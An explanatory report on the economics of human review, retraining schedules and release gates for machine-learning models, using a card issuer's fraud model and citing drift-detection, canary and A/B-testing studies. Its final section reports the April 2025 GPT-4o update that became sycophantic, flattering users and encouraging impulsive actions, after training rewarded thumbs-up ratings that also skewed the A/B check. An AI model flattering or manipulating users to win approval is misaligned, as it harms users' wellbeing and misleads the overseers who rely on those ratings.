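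Two systems with nearly the same accuracy can need very different amounts of human review. Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 AI agents on 750 audits of patient records, with a target of 76% correct. By themselves, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To reach the target, people had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's. The amount of review needed depends on whether the agent's confidence is lower when it is wrong. The study assumed how well clinicians would resolve the cases sent to them, so the review percentages would change with better or worse reviewers.

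A well-calibrated confidence score can still be useless for choosing which cases to check. A score is calibrated if, for example, 60% of the answers it rates at 0.6 are right. A fraud score that gave every payment a 0.2% chance of fraud would be perfectly calibrated if 0.2% of the card issuer's payments were fraudulent, but it would not help the issuer choose which ones to check. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a less extreme case. When they asked a small language model to rate its own answers, the ratings were among the best calibrated of the methods they tried, but they took only eight different values across 10,705 answers and barely separated right from wrong. A simple classifier that used the model's internal state was worse calibrated but much better at picking out errors. At one threshold, 95% of the answers it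 accepted were right, and it accepted 76% of all the right answers. Nearly all the questions came from one reading-comprehension dataset. The paper gives no guaranteed limit on the error rate among accepted answers, so a team should test its threshold on cases it didn't use to set that threshold.

Review capacity can matter as much as the score. *PixSim* (Zeimarani, Khatib and colleagues, 2026) simulates fraud checks on Pix, Brazil's instant-payment system, where a bank can hold a suspicious payment for 30 minutes by day or an hour at night. If nobody reviews the payment by then, it goes through. The study compares two alert policies. One used fixed thresholds and also blocked the most suspicious payments outright, while the other raised fewer alerts as the queue grew. With six analysts, victims lost 12% of the money at stake under the fixed policy and 22% under the queue-aware one. With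 three analysts, 77% of the fixed policy's alerts expired without review, compared with 12% for the queue-aware policy, and victims lost about the same under both.

An expired alert has a catch rate of zero, and the customer has still had to wait. Better scheduling can reduce the number of expired alerts without adding staff. When the simulated bank matched analysts' shifts to the times when payments arrived, the share of the fixed policy's alerts that expired fell from 52% to 2% for the same total hours. The simulator's developers warn that its absolute losses are probably too low.

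### When checking costs more than making

Automation makes new models cheaper to produce but doesn't make an engineer's review cheaper. Suppose the cost of a retraining run falls from EUR 2,000 to EUR 100, and the issuer retrains every day instead of every week. Its annual training bill falls from EUR 104,000 to EUR 36,500. If an engineer still reviews every release, the annual labour cost of review rises from EUR 20,800 to EUR 146,000, or from a sixth of the combined bill to four-fifths.

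Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that human verification is becoming the scarce input across the whole economy. In their model, more computing power and knowledge steadily reduce the cost of automating a task. The cost of verifying the result depends on an expert's wage, the expert's experience and the time it takes to learn whether the work was good. Companies can safely automate a task only if software is cheaper than a person and they can afford to verify the result. As automation gets cheaper, there are more tasks that software can do for less than a person but that are too expensive to verify.

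Companies may then deploy unverified work because they keep the savings while other people bear part of the harm. Under the expected-cost rule, if the card issuer could pass half of the EUR 600,000 in missed fraud on to its customers, its own expected saving from a review would be EUR 600, less than the EUR 680 cost. It would drop a review that is worthwhile when customers' losses are counted. Catalini and colleagues add that automating junior work removes the training that produces future experts, and that using AI to verify AI gives false confidence when both miss the same errors.

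The argument is theoretical, and part of it is true by definition. Catalini and colleagues count a check as verification only while it is hard to measure, and reclassify it as ordinary production once someone turns it into an automatic test. Human verification will always look scarce under that definition, even if automatic tests replace most of what reviewers do today.

They also count a long wait for results as a cost of verification. For the card issuer, the 30-day label delay makes a review more valuable, because it increases the loss from a fault that gets through. Whether a delay adds to the cost of a check depends on whether the check has to wait for the outcome. An engineer can find missing inputs in an hour without waiting for fraud labels, so the delay doesn't add to the cost of that check. It does add to the cost when the only way to check a decision is to wait for its outcome,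 as with some long-term investments.

### Where the calculation is weakest

**The chance of a rare fault.** The expected-cost rule needs a best estimate of p. If the team has had 52 clean releases and its earlier projects had one harmful release in 50, the combined record is one in 102, or about 1%. For the wrongful-blocks fault, the review then prevents an expected loss of about EUR 490 per release and isn't worth its cost. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 5.8% for p after 52 clean releases, but this is a pessimistic limit, and using it as the estimate would raise the loss prevented to almost EUR 2,900 per release.

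Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, recommend this kind of estimate, which combines the new data with existing knowledge, and warn that using upper bounds to be cautious can backfire in later decisions. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* adds that multiplying several upper bounds compounds the pessimism. With the earlier projects as a guide, the issuer would need only 24 clean releases, instead of 221, to bring its estimate below 1.36%. The estimate's weakness is that it depends on whether those projects were comparable. A best estimate is right for minimising average cost, but the upper bound is better if the issuer has promised a regulator or a customer that the fault rate is below some limit.

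**Very large losses.** An average loss can depend almost entirely on disasters that the team has never seen. Suppose 99 out of 100 harmful releases cost EUR 10,000 each and the other costs EUR 20 million. The true average is about EUR 210,000, but there is an 82% chance that a team's first 20 harmful releases all cost EUR 10,000. The team would then estimate L at EUR 10,000. With p at 2% and r at 50%, it would calculate that a review saves EUR 100, when it actually saves about EUR 2,100.

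Chatrath and colleagues allow for this by adding a limit on a measure of severe losses, such as the average loss in the worst 1% of cases. In this example that average is EUR 20 million, however small the typical loss. But a team can't estimate it from 20 ordinary incidents either. Without that estimate, a team can still set a hard cap on exposure, such as a program that stops the model when it blocks more than 3% of payments.

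**Harms without a price.** The issuer's EUR 5 for a wrongly blocked payment is an average over cases as different as a shopper who uses another card and a traveller who can't pay for a hotel at midnight. The result is sensitive to this figure, because without the canary the review is worth its cost only if a wrongful block costs more than about EUR 3.40. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (2024), which assigns fraud alerts to analysts with limited time, handles this uncertainty by testing its method with the cost ratio between the two kinds of error at a fifth and at five times its original value. A team can do the same with L, and doesn't need an exact price if the decision stays the same.

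Some harms should be left out of the cost calculation. Lonkar advises putting a monetary value on errors only where evidence supports the figure, and otherwise grouping errors by severity and setting a separate limit for each serious kind. Where no law or policy sets a limit, the team can calculate how bad a harm must be to justify a check. Suppose a release has a 0.5% chance of blocking mostly customers of one nationality, and the reviewer would catch that 40% of the time. The EUR 680 review is worth its cost if avoiding the harm is worth more than EUR 340,000. Managers may be able to agree that the harm exceeds that threshold without agreeing on an exact value.

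## Deciding when a model should be retrained

Every retraining run costs the card issuer money for training and often for a review, so its annual bill depends on how often it retrains. Few teams seem to calculate this cost. For *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production*, Shankar, Garcia and colleagues (2024) interviewed engineers whose retraining schedules ranged from hourly to every few months. None of them reported a scientific procedure for choosing a schedule. One engineer called the choice "finger to the wind". Another engineer's team started a new run as soon as the last one finished, every three or four hours.

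### The best interval when a model declines steadily

If a model gets worse at a steady rate, the best interval depends on only two figures. Let R be the cost of a run and s the amount that each day of model age adds to the daily loss. If the issuer retrains every T days, training costs R/T a day. The model's age rises from 0 to T and averages T/2, so staleness costs sT/2 a day:

daily cost = R/T + sT/2

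A longer interval lowers the training cost and raises the staleness cost. The total is lowest where its slope, −R/T² + s/2, is zero, which gives

T = √(2R/s)

For the issuer, R is EUR 2,000 and s is EUR 40, so the best interval is 10 days.

| Interval | Training, EUR per day | Staleness, EUR per day | Total, EUR per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 2,000 | 20 | 2,020 |
| 7 days | 286 | 140 | 426 |
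| 10 days | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| 30 days | 67 | 600 | 667 |
| 26 weeks | 11 | 3,640 | 3,651 |

The issuer's weekly schedule costs only EUR 26 a day more than the best one, and the convenience of a fixed weekday may be worth that. Misjudging s by a factor of four would make the interval half or twice as long as the best one, which costs only 25% more. The issuer can estimate s by keeping old models and scoring the same recent payments with models of different ages.

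Adding the EUR 680 human review to each run moves the best interval to about 11.6 days. This slightly overstates the effect, because the EUR 680 includes the cost of a day's delay, which depends on the age of the old model. Counting only the EUR 400 of labour as a fixed cost gives a best interval of about 11 days. If a run cost only EUR 100, the best interval would be 2.2 days without a reviewer and 5 days with one.

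The formula assumes that each run fully repairs the decline, which may not be true if the model's own decisions have shaped its training data. It also assumes a steady decline, but fraud may stay the same for months and then change overnight. *Optimal Resource Allocation for ML Model Training and Deployment under Concept Drift* (2025) concludes that the best policy depends on how long such stable periods last and on how losses grow. *RCCDA* (Piaseczny, Shisher and colleagues, 2025) points out that finding the best schedule on a limited budget would require knowing all future data. Other triggers are meant to improve on a calendar schedule by reacting to what has already happened.

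### Reacting to errors or to changed data

An error threshold is the simplest reactive trigger. Software averages the model's errors over its most recent labelled predictions and starts a retraining run when the average passes a set level. If the level is too low, random variation will trigger runs, and if it is too high, the model will do damage for longer before it is retrained.

A drift detector looks for a change in the error rate instead of a fixed level. ADWIN, short for adaptive windowing, is a widely used one that Bifet and Gavaldà introduced in 2007. It works as follows:

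1. It adds each new result to a window, as 1 for an error or 0 for a correct prediction.
2. It splits the window into an older and a newer part, at many different points, and compares their error rates.
3. If any difference is too large to be plausible as chance, it reports drift and discards the older results.
4. Otherwise it keeps them, and the window grows.

In the basic version, the difference between the two parts' error rates must exceed √(ln(4n/δ) / 2m). Here n is the number of results in the window, δ is the accepted risk of a false alarm, and m is the product of the two parts' sizes divided by their sum. With 250 results in each part and δ at 0.002, the error rate must change by about 23.5 percentage points. With 25,000 in each part, a change of about 2.7 points is enough.

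Rare errors are hard to monitor this way. Suppose thieves change their methods and the issuer's model blocks 60% of fraud instead of 70%. The 200 extra missed frauds raise the error rate across all payments by only 0.02 percentage points, and the basic formula would need almost two years of payments on each side of the change to detect that. Practical versions use a tighter limit when errors are rare, but would still need about two weeks. Among fraudulent payments alone, the share the model misses rises from 30% to 40%. If the issuer monitored only those payments, ADWIN could detect the rise from less than a day's fraud.

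Both triggers have to wait for labels. If the thieves change methods on the day of a weekly run, the first labels that show it arrive on day 30. The runs on days 7, 14, 21 and 28 don't help, because all their fraud labels are from before the change. An error-based trigger could start a run on day 31, and the first useful weekly run is on day 35. The error-based trigger therefore saves at most four days, or EUR 80,000, while the label delay costs EUR 600,000. Getting some labels sooner, for instance by phoning cardholders, would help much more.

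Some detectors avoid waiting for labels by monitoring the model's inputs. *Modyn* (2023) describes a pipeline system that can start training when incoming data differ enough from the data at the last trigger. Because this comparison needs no labels, the issuer could get a warning within days. But the model still can't learn the new kind of fraud until labels arrive, and the inputs may have changed in ways that don't affect its accuracy.

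### Calendar retraining against reactive triggers

*When to Retrain* (Dasari, 2026) compared a calendar, an error threshold and ADWIN as retraining triggers in 3,933 simulated runs. The runs covered abrupt, gradual and recurring drift, and varied the delay between starting a retrain and putting the new model into service. Each trigger could retrain the model at most 5, 10 or 20 times per data stream. Dasari used artificial data and two real datasets, one of network attacks and one of loan defaults.

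The following figures show the average accuracy on artificial data after drift began, for models that stayed fixed between retrains.

| Trigger | Abrupt drift | Gradual drift | Recurring drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar | 70.3% | 71.2% | 56.0% |
| Error threshold | 61.8% | 61.4% | 60.1% |
| ADWIN | 61.4% | 55.2% | 57.8% |
| No retraining | 48.9% | 50.1% | 52.5% |

Retraining on a fixed schedule worked best under abrupt and gradual drift. Reactive triggers did better under recurring drift, where the right answers kept switching between two patterns and a fixed schedule matched the switches only by luck, but this difference could be due to chance. The fixed schedule also worked best on both real datasets, though Dasari tested only three versions of each.

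The reactive triggers lost mainly because they used their retrains badly. When new models went into service quickly, the error threshold used up its whole allowance of retrains responding to random variation before the drift began. A longer deployment delay blocked new runs while one was in progress, which saved some retrains for later and raised the threshold's accuracy under abrupt drift from 49.3% to 71.7%. ADWIN retrained too rarely, using only 30% of its allowance under gradual drift. The hard cap on retrains probably exaggerates the calendar's advantage over the error threshold, since a real team with too many false alarms could pay for more runs.

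Delay can also cause scheduled retraining runs to be skipped. In one setting, retraining was scheduled every 500 steps, but each run took 520 steps from the start of training to release, so the simulator skipped every second run. The issuer has to keep that time below its retraining interval.

All of this mattered much less when the model updated slightly after every labelled case. None of 54 comparisons then showed a practically important difference between triggers, or between any trigger and no retraining. However, Dasari tested only a linear classifier that received each label immediately. The issuer waits 30 days for its labels, and a more complex model might not adapt as well from small updates.

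Dasari also considered a public fraud dataset with 590,000 payments, but rejected it because it had no consistent drop in accuracy to study, even though 190 of 428 features had shifted between its first and second halves. This is evidence against Google Cloud's rule that a pipeline should retrain when the data's statistics change a lot. With that many payments, a statistical test can detect shifts too small to matter. ADWIN, which monitored errors rather than features, did no better. Fraud was rare and the errors fluctuated so much that false alarms used up all the retrains before the midpoint in 51 of 54 trial settings.

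Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026), in *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, tested a decision-tree model with delayed labels on 13 data streams. When they counted a retraining run as equal to five wrong predictions or fewer, retraining on a fixed schedule ranked first on average among six policies, just ahead of retraining whenever ADWIN detected drift. When they counted a run as equal to 200 wrong predictions, the fixed schedule ranked fifth, though the policies differed little. They kept the schedule at one run per 2,700 cases throughout, but by the square-root formula, a run that counts for 200 times as much should happen about 14 times less often. Their result is therefore a good argument for adjusting the schedule to how heavily a run counts, but a weaker argument against schedules in general.

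Reactive triggers may be more useful to a company with many models. *MLOps Monitoring at Scale for Digital Platforms* (2025) reports on a platform that made forecasts for 32 boroughs and retrained a borough's model only when a test showed that the model's forecast errors had become unstable. On most days before August 2020, fewer than ten models needed retraining, whereas daily retraining would have included all 32.

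### Triggers that compare costs

A detector can identify an increase in errors, but not whether retraining the model is worth the expense. Mahadevan and Mathioudakis (2023), in *Cost-Effective Retraining of Machine Learning Models*, designed an algorithm called CARA (cost-aware retraining) to weigh the benefit of retraining against its expense. In their example, an estate agency's customers ask only about mansions. If the price of studio flats changes, the agency's model makes more errors on market data, but retraining it would help those customers little.

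CARA measures the model's errors on the newest labelled data, giving more weight to errors on cases that resemble the ones users are asking about. It then subtracts the same weighted error on the model's training data, because retraining on similar data wouldn't remove those errors. The result is the staleness cost. One version retrains when this cost passes a threshold, another when its running total does, and a third on a regular schedule. All three replay past data to find the settings with the lowest cost.

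To use CARA, a team needs recent labels and a stored history of data and user requests. The team also has to decide for itself how many errors a retraining run counts as, for example by treating a five-second run as equal to 150 wrong answers.

On a stream of electricity prices, the average cost of CARA's threshold version was 8% higher than that of the best schedule chosen in hindsight, while ADWIN's was 286% higher. CARA's cost was lower because it retrained less often, 2.4 times on average compared with 20 for ADWIN. The test also favored CARA because it measured cost with CARA's own formula for staleness. In Mahadevan and Mathioudakis's averages, ADWIN was 2 to 14 percentage points more accurate than the threshold version on all three real datasets, although they credited CARA with better accuracy than the detectors.

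CARA evaluates a model by its current errors. *When to retrain a machine learning model* (Regol, Schwinn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method, UPF, that instead forecasts future accuracy, including for models not yet trained. UPF fits a simple regression to a record of how well each past model did on each later dataset. The regression uses the dates of the training and test data, the gap between them and a summary of how the data have shifted, and its forecast is a range. UPF then adds up the likely cost of retraining now and of keeping the current model, and chooses the option with the lower cost in a bad case, at the 95th percentile.

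UPF needs a few past models with their data, about seven periods' worth in the main experiments. It also needs a planning horizon and the ratio between the cost of a run and the cost of errors, though a rough ratio was good enough in the researchers' tests. UPF had the lowest combined cost on six of seven datasets, and CARA narrowly beat it on the seventh, flight delays. When the cost of retraining was low on the electricity data, UPF retrained 2.5 times and reached 75% accuracy, while the best schedule in hindsight retrained 5.6 times and reached 83%.

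Regol and colleagues also derived a quick test of whether to retrain at all. The best number of retrains over T periods is at most

T − √(α/L)

where α is the cost of a run divided by the cost of getting every prediction in a period wrong, and L is the largest difference in error rate between one model and the next on the same data. If α is 0.9, successive models differ by at most one percentage point and the horizon is ten periods, the limit is about 0.5. That is less than one, so the team shouldn't retrain.

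*Cost-sensitive retraining via posterior learning debt* (Katz, 2026) proposes another measure of staleness for Bayesian models, which describe what they have learned as a probability distribution over their parameters, called the posterior. The company runs two copies of the model, keeping the one in service fixed while the other continues to learn from new data. The "posterior learning debt" is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their posteriors, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. Because the learning copy changes a little even when conditions are stable, Katz subtracts the debt normal for a model of that age. The company retrains when the remainder exceeds a threshold.

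Katz tested this on artificial data with 72 combinations of drift and retraining cost. The debt threshold beat a tuned calendar schedule in all 72, lowering costs by about a third on average. It beat CUSUM, a detector that adds up small losses until they pass a limit, in 58 of the 72, but by only 2.5% on average. Katz also tried a version closer to the theory, which converts the debt into an expected loss and compares that with the cost of retraining. It did worse than CUSUM.

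Katz, who works at Airbnb, also gave an example from the company, where a new payment policy in January 2024 changed how far ahead customers booked. The debt rule called for retraining six weeks later, 16 weeks before the next run on the company's six-monthly schedule. The example is encouraging, but a six-monthly schedule is easy to improve on. The method also needs a second model that learns continuously, a stable period for calibration, and a retraining cost in the same units as the prediction score. The experiments used a simple model with an exact formula for the divergence, which most production models lack.

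Software can also learn the retraining policy by trial and error. *Multi-objective drift-aware MLOps agent for model retraining* (V and Ji, 2026) applies this approach to a model that predicts flight delays. The learned policy updated the model in 1.6% of periods, compared with 9.9% for a fixed schedule, and scored better on a measure that combines precision and recall. But the model's balanced accuracy was only 50.6%, compared with 50% for guessing, so the result is weak evidence about how the approach would work for useful models.

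The card issuer has little reason to adopt any of these methods yet. If its model declines steadily, a better retraining schedule could save at most EUR 26 a day, or about EUR 9,400 a year, and engineers would have to build and maintain the new trigger. A trigger could be worthwhile if there were sudden changes and labels arrived soon enough for it to react.

### Models that nobody releases

A training run is useful only if the new model goes into service or helps to train one that does. Xin, Miao and colleagues (2021) examined 3,000 pipelines at Google in *Production Machine Learning Pipelines*. The pipelines had trained about 450,000 models over four months, and about 80% of the runs didn't lead to a release. If the issuer's pipeline had the same rate, each released model would cost EUR 10,000 in training instead of EUR 2,000.

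Some unreleased models were useful as starting points for later ones. Xin and colleagues allowed for this, and for work that several runs might share, and still estimated that more than 30% of all computation was wasted. They couldn't find a simple reason why so many models went unreleased. Runs with and without a release had similar data shifts and rates of code changes, and limits on how often a pipeline could release didn't explain it either.

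They then trained a classifier to predict, before the training step, whether a run would end in a release. In their test, it could have eliminated half the wasted computation without blocking any model that was later released. The pipelines date from 2021 or earlier, so today's share of unreleased models may be different. A team can check its own share by counting runs and releases. If most runs don't end in a release, the team may be retraining too often, or its gate may be rejecting good models.

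### Retraining decisions that need a person

None of these triggers can show why the data changed. In *Improving Automated Retraining of Machine-Learning Models*, Brower-Sinning criticised automated pipelines for simply refitting the old model to new data. A data scientist who retrains by hand compares the old and new data, checks where the model failed and what the consequences were, and then selects the training data. Brower-Sinning's team at the Software Engineering Institute, a US research centre, set out to automate parts of that work, but some of it requires information that isn't in the data.

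One example is a broken data source, such as the conversion error that doubles every amount. If engineers will fix the error next week, a model trained on doubled amounts will be wrong about the corrected ones. If the supplier has permanently changed its format, the issuer should adapt the model to it. Sadeghian and colleagues built a policy that refuses to retrain while inputs look corrupted, and tested it on flight data that they had deliberately corrupted. Policies that kept retraining scored 7 to 8% higher, probably because the corruption in that test never ended, so adapting the model to it was correct. Someone has to ask the supplier whether a change is permanent.

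A changed definition can also look like drift. If the issuer starts counting as fraud the payments that cardholders were tricked into approving, the model's measured error rate will jump even though thieves are doing nothing new. Automatic retraining would then mix labels from before and after the change, so the same kind of payment would be labelled genuine in some training cases and fraudulent in others. A person has to decide whether to relabel the old cases, drop them or train a separate model.

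The third case is an event that is unlikely to recur. A week-long failure of a rival card network might bring the issuer many unfamiliar customers and large purchases. For the first few days, the data could look much like the data that followed Airbnb's new payment policy, which was a lasting change and a good reason to retrain. An engineer who had read about the failure could exclude that week from the training data.

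People don't need to approve every run to catch such cases. The policy that Sadeghian and colleagues tested retrains the model automatically only if a detector has fired, at least 70% of the training window has labels, and accuracy has fallen by a set amount. If the detector fires but another condition isn't met, the software alerts a person. In tests with known drift dates, this policy retrained before the drift only an eighth to a third as often as one that retrained at every alarm, but its overall results were usually worse. The label condition would also be too strict for the card issuer. The training window starts at the change and its last 30 days never have labels, so the window would have to cover 100 days before 70% of it was labelled.

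The issuer could instead keep its weekly schedule and let software pause a run when the inputs shift sharply or someone changes a definition. Each pause would cost EUR 380 if an engineer needed half an hour to investigate (EUR 100) and the run started a day late (EUR 280). If the engineer always recognised the problem, the pauses would save money even if only one in 1,500 prevented the EUR 600,000 loss from a month of extra missed fraud.

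## Deciding whether a new model may be released

A retraining run produces a candidate model, which a careful team puts through several gates before it serves every customer. If a gate rejects a good model, the card issuer keeps the old one for another week and loses about EUR 2,000, but if it accepts a bad one, the issuer can lose EUR 600,000 from a month of extra missed fraud. Because the second mistake is so much more expensive, software can safely be allowed to stop a release at any gate. Whether it should also be allowed to approve a model depends on what the gate can detect.

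| Gate | What it catches | What it misses | Can software let a model through alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data validation | Missing columns, wrong types, impossible values | Wrong values that look plausible | Yes, if no source or definition has changed |
| Comparison with the current model | A general loss of accuracy on past cases | Faults that the stored data share, new kinds of fraud | Yes for routine retraining, no for new inputs |
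| Results by subgroup | Harm to groups that somebody listed | Harm to groups that nobody listed | Yes, unless some groups gain while others lose |
| Shadow run | Live inputs that differ from the training data | Reactions of customers and thieves | Yes, if the two models almost always agree |
| Canary release | Large harm that shows up quickly | Small harm, and harm that shows up late | Yes, for harm that software can measure at once |
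| Full rollout | Rare faults, once they do damage | Harm that nobody measures | Yes, if rollback works and nobody has raised a doubt |

### Gates that use stored data

Data validation takes the fewest resources of any release check and is the easiest to automate. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes the checks on a platform that runs over 20,000 training jobs a month. Software looks for wrong data types, shifted distributions and changes in the number of distinct values. Teams must also record missing values as missing instead of replacing them with a constant. If the issuer's software recorded a missing refund history as "0 refunds", a check for missing values would not find it.

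Plausible errors are harder to catch. Several engineers in *We Have No Idea How Models will Behave in Production until Production* described accidentally swapping the labels in their data, which leaves every column intact. Another said "no one knows how to set" the limits at which a data statistic should trigger an alarm.

The next gate compares the candidate with the current model on labelled cases. It can't catch a fault that is also present in the stored data. Engineers in the same study typically discovered data leakage only after release. Data leakage means training a model on information that won't be available when it makes a prediction, and the refund-history fault was a variant of it. The issuer's fraud labels are also at least 30 days old, so a model that fails on a kind of fraud that first appeared this week can still pass.

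Comparing each new model only with the current one also allows a slow decline. Suppose the gate tolerates a drop of 0.2 percentage points in the share of fraud the issuer blocks, because a drop that small could be chance. If every weekly model were that much worse than the last, the share would fall by about 10 points in a year, even though every model passed the gate. The gate therefore also needs a fixed minimum for the share of fraud blocked.

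Everyone on the team has to use the same test. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), an earlier version of the interview study, describes a company where each engineer kept a slightly different copy of the evaluation code. This made faults in service harder to trace, and the company began to standardise its tests. But standard tests are slower to change, and many teams want to change theirs often to add cases from recent failures. At one company, three people met weekly to review failed predictions, and analysts then collected similar cases for the test data.

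An average can also hide harm to a small group. Suppose 1% of the issuer's payments come from cardholders abroad, and a new model wrongly blocks 10% of their good payments instead of 0.5%. The overall rate rises only from 0.5% to about 0.6%. Software will catch this if somebody has listed travellers as a group to check, but teams often overlook such groups until after release. One engineer in the interviews looked for them systematically, by sorting test cases by the model's errors and building a separate test set for each weak group.

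Software can't settle a conflict between groups unless people have already decided whose interests come first. One company in the interviews used fixed rules to protect critical customers, such as hospitals at the start of the Covid pandemic, and sometimes held back changes that improved its overall results.

### Shadow runs

A shadow run uses live inputs, so it would have exposed the missing refund histories within minutes. It can also cover every payment. If a new model would block 60% of fraud instead of 70%, a one-day shadow run shows 6,190 blocks, compared with 6,390 for the current model. Both models score the same payments, so the gap isn't due to differences between customers. But a better model that wrongly blocks 200 fewer good payments would produce the same count, so an engineer has to look at the payments on which the models disagree.

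The shadow run also collects labels that a canary would not. When the new model would block a payment that the current model approves, the payment goes through, and the issuer later learns whether it was fraudulent.

Uber uses shadow runs in more than 75% of its critical online applications and planned to reach 100% in the second half of 2025. The default shadow run is fully automatic but so far mainly detects shifts in the model's predictions. Teams with more complicated business rules can set up their own comparison, which takes more work.

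Shadow runs can't show how people will react to a model's outputs. *Operationalizing Machine Learning* gives the example of recommender systems, whose users can't respond to recommendations they never see. The issuer has the same problem with thieves, who may change their methods once a new model starts to block them.

Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter for engineers who run large services, adds that a live system and its shadow copy may share stored results, which distorts speed measurements. Google considers copied traffic harder to set up than a canary, whereas the practitioners in the review by Amou Najafabadi and colleagues found shadow runs less work. Which is harder probably depends on the product. Discarding a fraud score is easy, but a copied request to a payment system could charge a customer twice.

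### How many payments a canary needs

A canary exposes real customers to the new model, so the team should know in advance how many cases it needs. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022) explain the usual formula in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*. Let δ be the difference in rates that the team wants to detect, p the rate midway between the two, and n the number of cases each model handles. The measured difference varies by chance, with a standard error of √(2p(1 − p)/n).

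To keep false alarms to 5%, software reports a difference only if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference, which statisticians call 80% power, δ must be another 0.84 standard errors above that limit. So δ must equal 2.8 standard errors, which gives

n = 2 × 2.8² × p(1 − p)/δ² ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

A canary that handles 1% of the issuer's payments receives about 10,000 a day, including 20 fraudulent ones and, in the earlier example, 100 from travellers.

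| Change to detect | Cases per group | Time for a 1% canary |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful blocks rise from 0.5% to 2.5% | 590 payments | Under 2 hours |
| Wrongful blocks rise from 0.5% to 0.55% | 334,000 payments | 33 days |
| Wrongful blocks of travellers rise from 0.5% to 10% | About 90 payments from travellers | About a day |
| Missed fraud rises from 30% to 40% | 364 frauds | 18 days, plus 30 days for labels |

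The issuer can't tell immediately which blocks are wrongful, so its software would have to count all blocks. That raises the first figure to about 650 payments, which still takes less than two hours. Checking subgroups such as travellers is useful in the canary too, because software that monitored only the overall rate would need about ten days to detect the same fault.

The formula assumes groups of equal size. *All about sample-size calculations for A/B testing* (2023) notes that equal groups keep the total number of cases as low as possible. The issuer does not need to limit the old model's cases, because that model already serves the other 99% of payments. With this larger comparison group, the canary needs only about half as many payments as the formula gives. Detecting the rise to 0.55% would still take 17 days. The issuer releases a model every week, and Google strongly advises against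 running two canaries at once, so a canary has to finish before the next release.

A larger canary is faster. If half of all payments went to each model, both groups would reach 334,000 payments in 16 hours, and the small fault would have cost only about EUR 835. But if the new model were badly broken and blocked every payment it received, each minute would cost about EUR 1,700, compared with EUR 35 in a 1% canary. The issuer should therefore start with two hours at 1% and then run a day at 50%. Google recommends such stages, using a small one to catch clear failures such as crashes and larger ones for measures that are harder to interpret.

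A canary test can give the wrong result even when it is the right size. If a fault is exactly as large as the team planned for, the test misses one faulty model in five. A good model has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly worse on any one measure. With 12 independent measures, which is about the maximum Google suggests, 26% of good releases would trigger at least one false alarm.

The comparison between the new and old models can also mislead. Comparing the new model's results from Monday with the old model's from the weekend mixes the effect of the release with the effect of the day, so both models should run at the same time. An hourly error count is unsuitable for a 30-minute canary because it includes errors from before the canary began. One model's response can change what the other receives. A cardholder whose payment the new model blocks may try again and reach the old one, so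 the issuer should assign each card, rather than each payment, to one model.

Some teams want proof that a new model is better before they release it. Kohavi and colleagues show how often a statistically significant improvement is false. By their figures, only 8% of the ideas Airbnb's search team tested were real improvements, compared with 33% at Microsoft. At Airbnb's rate, 26% of statistically significant improvements would be false even with 80% power, and 59% with 20% power. Small tests also exaggerate the gains they find, which may be one reason some engineers in the 2022 interviews saw gains shrink in the later stages of a release.

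### Full rollout and automatic rollback

The companies in the 2022 interviews released models in one to four stages. Many started with 1% of traffic, and one engineer said the process could take several months. Their pipelines retrained models automatically, but engineers reviewed the results and supervised each move to the next stage.

Uber has automated more of this. Its platform automatically rolls back a canary release if error rates, response times or processor use pass set limits. Those limits mainly detect software that isn't running properly, so a fraud model that quickly approved payments on stolen cards might stay within all of them. Uber also monitors the distribution of each model's scores, and in high-risk cases it can block a release until someone resolves the problem.

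To encourage teams to use these protections, Uber gives each family of models a safety score. It combines four measures:

- the share of models that a team has evaluated in the last 30 days
- the share of releases that went through a shadow run
- the share of code that automatic tests cover
- the share of models with active monitoring and alerts

The score records only whether checks exist, so a gate with a badly chosen limit can add as much to it as a gate with a good one. Uber says that problems that once lingered for days now surface within hours, but it gives no figures for harmful releases before and after the change.

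The card issuer can let software complete a routine rollout if last week's model is ready to take over again. To detect missed fraud, the issuer would still need to run the old model in shadow mode and phone cardholders.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Human testers can notice harm that no gate measures, but a company then has to decide how much weight to give their concerns. OpenAI faced that decision in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI first published a short explanation, which the software developer Willison (2025) called "relatively thin". OpenAI's later and fuller account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes the checks before launch.

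| Check | What it covered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality, general usefulness | Generally good |
| Hands-on testing by experts | How the model behaves in conversation | Some testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mainly harm by malicious users, and answers on subjects such as suicide | No test for sycophancy |
| A/B test, in which a small group of users tries the new version | Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences, usage | Users seemed to like it |

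The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One rewarded the model in training for answers that users rated with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI also used thumbs-up ratings to judge the update in the A/B test. The test was a poor independent check because flattery could raise the ratings there as well as in training.

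The model's instructions may have contributed to the fault. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* quotes Aidan McLaughlin, an OpenAI model designer, who said that the update launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects". A system message contains standing instructions that the model receives with each conversation. A release gate should test the model together with its system message, because users get both.

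OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but its testers didn't mention it by name. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The update had good test results, and the company had to decide whether a few subjective remarks were reason enough to hold it back. It released the update because users in the A/B test had responded well, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

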